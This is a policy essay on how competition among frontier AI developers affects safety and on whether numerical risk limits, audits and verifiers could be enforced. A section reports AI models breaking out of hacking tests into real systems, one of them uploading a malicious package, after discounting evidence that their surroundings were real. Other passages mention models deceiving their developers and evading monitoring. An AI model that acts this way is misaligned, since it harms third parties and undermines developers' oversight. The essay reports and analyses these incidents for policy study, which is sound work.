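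The federal government relies mainly on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump told a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework under which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). In August the leading companies met officials at the White House. A voluntary framework followed, but the government kept its contents private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

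The US government has nevertheless intervened without a numerical limit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release in June, under an export-control directive that cited national security. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Such orders can keep a dangerous product off the market, but they don't define an acceptable level of risk, so developers have no target that they could find cheaper ways to meet.

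### The Race to the Top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that competition can raise safety standards even without a limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and "market-like forces" then push other companies to adopt it. He does not use the term to mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

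His main example is recruitment. He writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

Competition for researchers can make some safety practices worth their cost. Suppose a practice costs $50m a year and attracts ten researchers, each worth $10m a year to the company. The company gains a net $50m a year, and rivals that lose those researchers have a reason to copy the practice. Once every company has copied it, none has a hiring advantage, but a company that dropped it would lose researchers. The industry therefore keeps the safeguard even though customers don't pay for it.

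Recruitment is less likely to cover the cost of expensive precautions. A six-month release delay that cost $5bn would have to attract 500 such researchers to pay for itself. A practice also attracts candidates only if they can see it. They can easily find out whether a company publishes its test results, but not whether its next model has a 1% or a 0.5% chance of contributing to a disaster. AI companies therefore have a reason to concentrate on what recruits notice, much as carmakers strengthened the side of the car that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested.

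Amodei does not name the practices or the companies that adopted them, and his account makes his own firm look good. Companies often know why candidates turned them down and when they changed their own policies. That information could be used to check his account, but nobody seems to have published it.

#### Published safety policies

The spread of written safety policies is better documented. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in February 2025. These rivals evidently borrowed from one another, because their policies share a structure. Each company names dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and says which safeguards it will add when a model approaches them.

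They also had other reasons to write these documents. The nonprofit evaluator METR had developed and promoted the idea. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to say what level of severe risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. California then made frameworks compulsory for large developers. The dates fit Amodei's explanation and government pressure equally well.

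Rivalry does not always prevent cooperation on safety. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and forfeited the contract, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. OpenAI then made its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar restrictions. Anthropic's example may have helped if those restrictions are as strong as the ones it wanted, but if they are weaker, the Pentagon found a more willing supplier.

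#### What customers ask for

Customers reward some kinds of safety. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it advertised that the model was harder than its rivals to fool with instructions hidden in a web page or document. A business that lets an AI agent read its email has good reason to want this protection. Tsoy's model of chatbot suppliers predicts that companies will pay to prevent such everyday faults.

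But customers may mean something different by safety. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026), Mills reports that some customers see open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as safer, and often cheaper, than the leading companies' models. A bank that runs such a model on its own computers keeps control of its data. But criminals can also download the model and remove its safeguards, so a model that is safer for the customer may be more dangerous for everyone else.

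Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a "very real" race to the bottom. He adds that a company can do more to raise other companies' standards if it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. He believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. In Gan's race model, each additional lab made the race more dangerous. Anthropic has made the world safer only if its influence on other companies outweighs both its own contribution to the danger and the extra speed. Amodei now also wants legislation, including mandatory risk assessments and limits on the pace of development, so he evidently does not expect example alone to be enough.

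### Promises that depend on rivals

Several companies have written their competitors into their safety policies.

| Company and policy | What the policy says about other developers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Whether it adopts the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
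| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | It looks for catastrophes that its model would "uniquely" enable, so a danger counts for less if a rival's model already poses it |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, February 2026 | It separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do |

Before OpenAI can relax anything under its clause, it must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company makes these judgements itself.

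Anthropic's revision went further. Its earlier policy had promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, and version 3.0 withdrew that promise. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument is unusually direct evidence that competition affected a safety policy, since a company has little to gain from admitting it.

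The argument is open to question. When one lab in Gan's model slowed down alone, it lost a great deal, but the chance of catastrophe still fell from 75% to 57%. All the labs in the model are equally careful, however. If the lab that pauses is the one whose research makes everybody's AI models safer, its absence could do more harm than Gan's model suggests.

According to the Future of Life Institute, by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger line, and some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Such a clause lets the least careful company influence all the others. If each of four developers has a 10% chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards, there is a 34% chance that at least one will, and the others may then relax their own rules.

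Conditional promises can also support restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms may both hold back because each expects the other to speed up in response to cheating. For this to work, each company must be able to see what its rivals are doing, and must restore its safeguards when they restore theirs. The published clauses are much clearer about when a company may relax its safeguards than about when it must restore them.

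#### Haste and money

The most direct evidence of haste comes from people who test the models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to look for dangers in its newest models, down from several months for earlier ones, and that testers blamed competition for the change. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Both statements may be true. Automated tests are quicker, but a team with only a few days has less time to investigate an odd result.

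The sums have grown since then. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, which frontier developers can justify only by earning profits and keeping ahead of their competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Basu, Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". That implies he thought a stock market listing might make such decisions harder. However, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30bn at the same time from private investors, who will also expect a return.

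The Future of Life Institute found that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually abandoned their bans on military uses and began to seek defence partnerships. Competition for contracts is one likely reason, along with patriotism, government pressure and the war with Iran.

### What the 2026 index found

The Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety practices twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators until 3 June, and seven outside experts graded the results from A to F.

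| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

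Of the eight companies graded in both editions, one improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. If a race to the top were improving the whole industry, most grades should have risen. Part of the decline may reflect stricter marking, because the latest edition added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and the experts may have expected more as the models became more powerful.

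The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that five companies have published or updated fuller frameworks, but says these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. It recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI end its leaders' power to overrule its safety advisory group. It could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement.

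A numerical limit is of little use if the company can choose a lenient one. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it would deploy a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on a particular test of honesty, a threshold that is measurable but very generous. The Future of Life Institute also found that xAI had no procedure linking its thresholds to release decisions, and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

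Tegmark heads the institute, Russell was one of the seven experts, and both were campaigning for legal limits long before this edition appeared, so the institute is not a neutral examiner. Companies also score higher for publishing more, so a careful company that publishes little will score badly. But anyone can check whether a framework contains a number, and the companies' own documents largely support the criticism. Mistral's last place is harder to interpret. The company is based in the EU, which has the strictest of the three laws, but the EU could not fine these developers until August, after the index appeared.

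Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that the companies would act only if well-funded developers in several countries, including China, stopped together on identical terms that everyone could verify. None offered to go first, and labs in Gan's model would be just as unwilling to do so. The companies also didn't specify what would start or end the pause.

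### Models that broke out of their tests

In the summer of 2026, AI models from several companies broke into real computer systems while developers were testing the models' hacking skills. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explained that testers had told the Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it did not find that they had tried to conceal anything in these four cases.

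Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which their models also reached beyond the test environment. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

No public evidence shows that competition caused any of these break-ins. The immediate cause at Anthropic was an error in setting up a test, which a monopolist or a government laboratory could also have made. Four companies had similar accidents within months of one another. They may all have been in a hurry, but their models had also become good at hacking at about the same time. A gap in a test environment that was harmless when models were weaker could now let a model reach a third party's computer.

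The strongest hint of a commercial motive concerns OpenAI. According to a New York Times report that Basu cites, the company's leaders dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models broke into other organisations' systems. Competition might explain their decision, but so might overconfidence or reasonable doubt about the warnings.

Economic theory suggests that rivalry worsened the problem but did not create it. Sealing off a test network takes time, and an escape mostly harms outsiders, so even a developer without rivals would have too little reason to check the network thoroughly. If a rival is close behind, each day spent checking also shrinks the developer's lead. To find out how much rivalry mattered, investigators would need the companies' internal schedules and messages from before the tests.

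The companies disclosed the incidents even though the law may not have required it. SB 53 makes developers report "critical safety incidents", which mainly cover death, injury, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their own developer. A break-in that hurts nobody and involves no such deception probably doesn't count. Openness therefore seems to have spread between rivals, as Amodei would predict. But the victims could have gone public themselves, which gave each company a reason to disclose first.

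### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The Accord has one page of text and one of signatures. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino describes:

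1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including any risk of cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. They should also ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

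The Accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, according to Basu.

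None of the four layers sets a maximum acceptable risk. The auditors check whether controls work as intended, so the result depends on what the company intended. A monitor designed to catch 60% of attempted break-ins passes if it catches 60%. The terms Mascellino describes also do not specify who chooses and pays the outside auditor. In Gujarat, auditors selected and paid by the factories passed many plants that were over the legal limit. Because the Accord does not restrict how fast anyone develops AI, the labs in Gan's model race exactly as before.

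The Accord still improves on a private promise because six companies have publicly accepted the same list. Employees, journalists and investors can ask each of them whether it has an outside auditor and an independent board committee. If Amodei is right about recruitment, a company that ignored the list would have trouble hiring. In October the White House and some of the leading developers added a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it a path towards a self-regulation standard and in many ways a positive step.

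#### A standards body without a regulator

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile been planning an organisation to write standards for them, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have not said how it would enforce the standards.

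They modelled the plan on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA has strong powers because the law backs it. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and it can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. An expelled broker loses its business, whereas a developer that left a voluntary AI body could keep selling its models.

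The three companies originally wanted federal oversight as well, but Stan reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic made a similar case in Europe, arguing that industry practices developed alongside government oversight could prevent a competitive "race to the bottom". Companies would have less need of such a body if they expected the market to reward safety sufficiently.

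Cooperation between competitors also has risks. In the 1960s, American carmakers allegedly used an industry agreement to avoid competing on emission controls. Three developers that jointly decide which tests are reasonable could likewise agree on tests they all already pass.

### Whose rivals would pay

Critics accuse the leading companies of regulatory capture, or getting the state to write rules that serve an industry's interests. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of this, saying it used fear to obtain rules that would damage start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly because it exempted smaller companies from its main requirements.

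By July 2026, the heads of three leading developers were each promoting a different kind of regulation (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Amodei wanted a federal agency like the FAA, with the power to block releases from the start. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a standards body funded by industry and overseen by government. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but might later become a condition of selling a model. Altman proposed an American-led international forum that would certify companies and countries and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. Axios noted that the three companies already have the lawyers and security teams that such rules would require.

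They answer that they want to regulate only the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Exempting other models matters because a fixed paperwork cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance costs any developer $20m a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50bn, but 4% for one that earns $500m. In Puller's model, a firm gains from a stricter rule only if the rule raises its rival's unit cost by more than twice as much as its own. A fixed cost spread over far fewer sales could easily do that. SB 53 puts most of its duties only on developers with revenue above $500m, so it gives the leaders little advantage over start-ups.

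The accusation is more convincing where the leading companies help to write the rules in private. Nolan reports that smaller AI labs were unhappy with the unpublished federal framework, and a company cannot easily prepare for requirements it has not seen. The planned standards body raises the same problem, since its three founders would influence which tests count and which auditors qualify. Rules could also exclude open-weight developers. A developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so it could not comply with a standard that required it to be able to withdraw a dangerous one. There may be a good safety reason for such a requirement, but it would also remove the leaders' cheapest competitors.

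AI companies have opposed some regulation, which complicates the claim that they seek rules for their own benefit. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later helped to fund a political group that opposes many state AI laws. Whatever the companies' motives, regulators can judge a proposed rule by whether it reduces a specific danger and whether a small company with a safe model could comply at a reasonable cost.

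### What the record cannot settle

Nobody can observe how the same companies would have behaved without rivals. No single-developer frontier AI industry exists for comparison, and no country has kept competition out while everything else stayed the same.

The closest comparison is the period before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it was worried about misuse. Google kept its own conversational model from the public, partly because it feared damage to its reputation. Within four months of ChatGPT's launch, Google had opened a chatbot, Bard, to the public. Competition almost certainly hastened that release. But ChatGPT had also shown that people wanted such a product and would tolerate its mistakes, so even a monopolist might have become more willing to release one. An earlier release also does not prove that the product was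 more dangerous.

Comparing companies with one another is no easier, because the three developers with the highest grades in the 2026 index are also among the richest and most closely watched. Success may make it easier for a company to be cautious, or journalists and governments may demand more from famous firms. The weaker teams take the most risk in the version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model where each team knows only its own capability, and xAI's fall from D to F might fit that pattern. But the index cannot distinguish a company that takes more risks from one that publishes less.

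The number of disclosed accidents is also a poor measure, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that does not look. Four disclosures from Anthropic might mean that its testing was careless, that its investigators were diligent, or both.

If companies had to record how long they tested each model, researchers could see whether testing became shorter after a rival announced a release date. Those records would show how competition affects testing when there is no limit. Researchers would still have to infer from other industries how developers would compete under a binding limit, because no frontier developer has yet had to meet one.

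## Whether a limit on AI risk could be measured and enforced

The most specific proposal for a numerical limit on AI risk comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Gan used in his race model. In late July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter. It asked the US government to support pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance. A week later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four ways the government could do this at home:

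1. Stop companies from improving frontier models for a time, including models they use only internally.
2. Make companies spend at least 70%, say, of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish.
3. Let companies automate AI research only with older models, for example those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Set a maximum level of risk, and have outside assessors estimate whether each company is below it.

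Lifland and colleagues think the fourth option would be best if the government could do it well. Their example limit would require companies to incur less than 1% existential risk per month. Existential risk usually means the risk of human extinction or of a disaster from which humanity never recovers.

A limit of 1% a month would allow a risk of about 11% a year (1 − 0.99¹²), which is about 11 million times Russell's ceiling of one in 100 million. If the limit applied to each company separately, five companies at the maximum would together create a risk of about 45% a year.

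A limit of 1% a month looks less strange when compared with the risk the group fears without one. The group's estimate, which Gan uses, is a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months. That works out at about 7% a month, so companies would have to become much safer to meet the limit. Hubinger's estimate of 10% over a decade, spread evenly, is only about 0.09% a month, and at that level the limit would change nothing. Whether companies would have to change therefore depends on which estimate the assessors believe.

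Lifland and colleagues predict that under such a limit companies would have a reason to agree on AI algorithms that were ten times less efficient but safer. Without a limit, a company that adopted such algorithms alone would ruin itself. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, needing ten times as much puts a company about 20 months behind its rivals. If the limit forbids an efficient algorithm with a risk of 2% a month but allows an inefficient one with a risk of 0.5%, the inefficient one is the fastest legal way to advance. Companies could also advance quickly whenever they had strong evidence of safety, and then use the more capable models for safety research.

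The group put this option last because it needs the most preparation. It also warned that risk assessment is subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could misuse this kind of limit more easily than the others.

### The same group's objection

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project on 30 November, argues against relying on such assessments now. It discusses a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors are not convinced, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

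Westover's main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement while under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Companies would then carry on as dangerously as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". Regulators could also favour one company over another without anyone being able to prove it.

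He also objects to judging only whether a model is safe to deploy, because spies could steal the recipe for a dangerous model from a company that never releases one. Waiting for clear danger may also leave too little time to stop. And a company that may lose permission when its model misbehaves has less reason to run tests that could provoke misbehavior, such as hacking exercises.

The point about theft is weaker against the August proposal, which would limit all the risk a company creates. Poor security would add to that risk, so fixing it would be one way to comply. The main objection applies equally to both proposals. Lifland commented on a draft of Westover's post. The two posts differ more on whether anyone could run the ideal system soon than on what that system would be.

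Westover would start with rules that need no estimate of risk, such as a six-month wait before a new model may help with AI research, or a cap on the compute spent on that research. Inspectors could check these much more easily than a limit on risk. But a compute cap would slow safe and dangerous designs alike, and would make a safer algorithm that needs ten times as much compute even less attractive. Such rules would give people more time without rewarding safety, while a limit on risk would reward safety only if somebody could measure it.

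### How researchers estimate AI risk

Developers' safety policies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an industry brief, accepts that these are only an indirect proxy for risk. A test may show that a model can write working attack software, but not how many criminals will use the model, how well their victims are protected or how much damage will follow.

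Researchers estimate risk from an AI model's capabilities by tracing a scenario step by step, as nuclear engineers do for a meltdown. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of evidence they can use and the weaknesses of each. Capability tests are less informative if models reach top scores or recognise that they are being tested. Records of past incidents are incomplete and rarely show what the AI contributed. Experts can fill the gaps, but they are expensive to consult and struggle to judge well without data.

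#### A model of nine cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, made one of the first attempts to put all this together. They worked in six steps:

1. They chose nine types of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies.
2. They expressed the yearly damage from each type as the number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success. The chance of success was itself a product of the chances of completing each stage, such as getting into the network.
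3. They estimated every factor for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. They chose two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators of what an AI system can do.
5. They asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. They combined the answers into a range of expected yearly damage.

If 100 criminal gangs each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $500,000 of damage per success, the expected damage is $50m a year. If AI raised these figures modestly, to 120 gangs, 30 attempts, 8% and $600,000, the expected damage would more than triple to about $173m a year, because the factors multiply.

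Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the four factors could be half or double the best guess, the total could be a sixteenth of the estimate or 16 times as large. Murray and colleagues therefore asked for ranges as well as best guesses. For quantities with no natural maximum, they turned a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b into an average of

(a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

An expert who thinks 20 attempts most likely, but anything from 10 to 100 possible, is therefore treated as expecting about 32. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. It repeated this many times to produce a spread of results.

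AI systems available in late 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because the estimates with AI had narrower ranges than those without it. If the best guess in the example stays at 20 but the range shrinks to between 15 and 25, the average drops from 32 to 20. An assessor can therefore reduce an estimate by more than a third just by expressing more certainty.

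Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the models' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But the models' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times the models'.

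The human answers were uneven too. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of its value without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same estimate regardless of how capable the AI was. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an earlier workshop in which two groups of experts reached different conclusions through discussion.

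Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They assumed that defenders would not improve, which probably makes the estimates too high. They also asked about average damage, which may give too little weight to rare disasters. For now, the model is mainly useful because critics can use it to identify exactly which assumption they disagree with. A regulator could examine a company's estimate in the same way, but only if the company had to publish each step.

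#### From ransomware to catastrophe

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts cannot yet list many of the possible AI catastrophes, let alone give them probabilities. They propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Such exercises would lengthen the list of possible disasters, but nobody could tell when it was complete.

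Researchers can also ask experts to estimate a risk directly, without working through the steps that lead to harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or losses above $100bn. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be about 85% or higher. The risks surely overlap, which makes the combined chance lower, but a regulator with a single limit for all AI risk would have to decide how much lower.

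*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that language models' estimates of this risk averaged 10.2%, with nine in ten models between 3.5% and 15.8%, while human experts did not converge. Similar estimates from models trained on much the same text are weak evidence that the estimates are right. The typical estimate also rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, so a company could nearly halve its estimated risk by using one of the cheapest models instead of one of the most expensive.

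A legal limit would also need a rule for combining assessors' estimates. If five assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1% and 10%, the company passes a 1% limit if the rule uses the median, 0.5%, but fails if it uses the average, 2.4%. Regulators could not learn from experience which figure is right in time to act on it. By the rule of three, confirming that the risk is below 1% a month would take 25 years without a catastrophe, and the models change every few months.

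### Risk thresholds or capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers whether companies and regulators should use such limits, and argues that they have several advantages over capability thresholds. A limit on risk concerns the harm itself, while a capability threshold may restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless. A company can measure the risks of hacking and of biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and spend its safety budget where it does the most good. If the limit is set in advance, the company also can't decide after seeing the result that the risk was acceptable.

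They made Tegmark's argument about cheaper and better safety measures too, but warned that companies could exploit the uncertainty to produce low estimates.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the risk estimates, require outside assessors, or give each assessor only part of the question. For a biological attack, one assessor might judge how much a model helps with the idea, another how much it helps with obtaining the material, and so on through five stages. Dividing the work makes it harder for any one person to steer the result, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the assessors share. If each of the five lowered their probability by 20%, the estimated risk of the whole attack would fall by 67%, because the five probabilities are multiplied together.

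Koessler and colleagues considered unreliable estimates the strongest argument against risk thresholds. Regulators would also have to decide which of a general-purpose model's many uses its developer should be responsible for, and how much risk the benefits justify. Koessler and colleagues replied that companies already weigh risks against benefits implicitly whenever they release a model. They recommended using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and relying primarily on capability thresholds for now because test results are much less uncertain than risk estimates.

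The argument for relying on capability tests has weakened since 2024, and the 22 experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues also worried that companies might game the tests. Risk estimation has improved, but from a very low level. Researchers have published quantitative models like the one for cyberattacks, and Jackson and others have proposed a second kind, which maps how causes influence one another and could be used to trigger a pause when the probability of harm passes a threshold. The EU's code of practice now calls for companies to use "state of the art" methods to model and estimate risk, but according to Jackson and colleagues, nobody agrees on what those methods are.

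### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders with enough access can find things a company's own report misses. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which used the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Even if the understatement was an honest mistake, a company subject to a risk limit would benefit from such a mistake.

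Before publishing the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Competition therefore limited what the public could check, but a regulator could read the full report in confidence.

Since October, six METR staff have had roughly the same access as Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* says that the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each working within an agreed scope. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that they publish independently, though the company can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

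These terms give evaluators more independence than Gujarat's auditors had before the reform. METR's criticism of Anthropic suggests that evaluators can be independent even when a company has invited them in. But this was a mild test, because it involved only one company and no product launch depended on the result. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming more difficult to monitor, which makes evaluators' work harder.

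### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditors must take on trust. Dean Ball, Tegmark's opponent in the 2025 debate, is a listed contributor, though not all contributors endorse every claim.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
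| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment | Now |
| 2 | Months | $1m or more | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs | 2026, with some investment |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

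Brundage and colleagues recommend that all frontier developers meet the first level and that the most advanced soon meet the second. The top two levels need technology that does not exist yet, such as tamper-proof records of everything a company's chips have done, and companies would have to open almost everything to inspection. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since even $5m a year is only 0.01% of $50bn in annual revenue.

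An audit makes it much harder for a company to lower its risk estimate in some ways. At the second level, auditors repeat some of the company's tests and can catch it reporting only favourable results. They are less likely to catch a mistake that the whole industry shares, and even at the third level, the best available safety techniques may have unknown weaknesses. An audit also doesn't set a maximum risk. A company with a safer design gets a better report, but the report is worth money only if customers, insurers or regulators act on it.

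To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and AI companies. At the third level, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

### Verifiers chosen by the government

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would go further and have the government choose some of the inspectors. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes three phases. In the first, government examiners would inspect every covered developer themselves. In the second, which would begin once enough qualified private firms existed, each developer would choose one firm for each area of risk to work alongside the government. In the third, two private firms would examine each area, one chosen by the developer and one by the government.

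Developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator. ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from one developer, and make verifiers rotate. If the two examiners reached markedly different results, the regulator would investigate. This closely resembles the reform that made Gujarat's auditors more honest, in which engineering colleges repeated the auditors' measurements, as the second examiner would here. A developer would gain much less from finding a lenient verifier, but the comparison wouldn't expose a flawed test if two honest examiners both used it, because their results would still agree.

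ARI's standards would set thresholds for how models behave and perform in tests, not for the probability of a catastrophe. Such thresholds are easier to check and leave less room for optimistic calculations. The FAA did something similar when it counted engine shutdowns instead of waiting for aircraft to lose both engines. A company with a safer design would benefit if the tests measured the behaviour that leads to disaster. Otherwise, it would benefit more from training its models to pass the tests than from making them safer.

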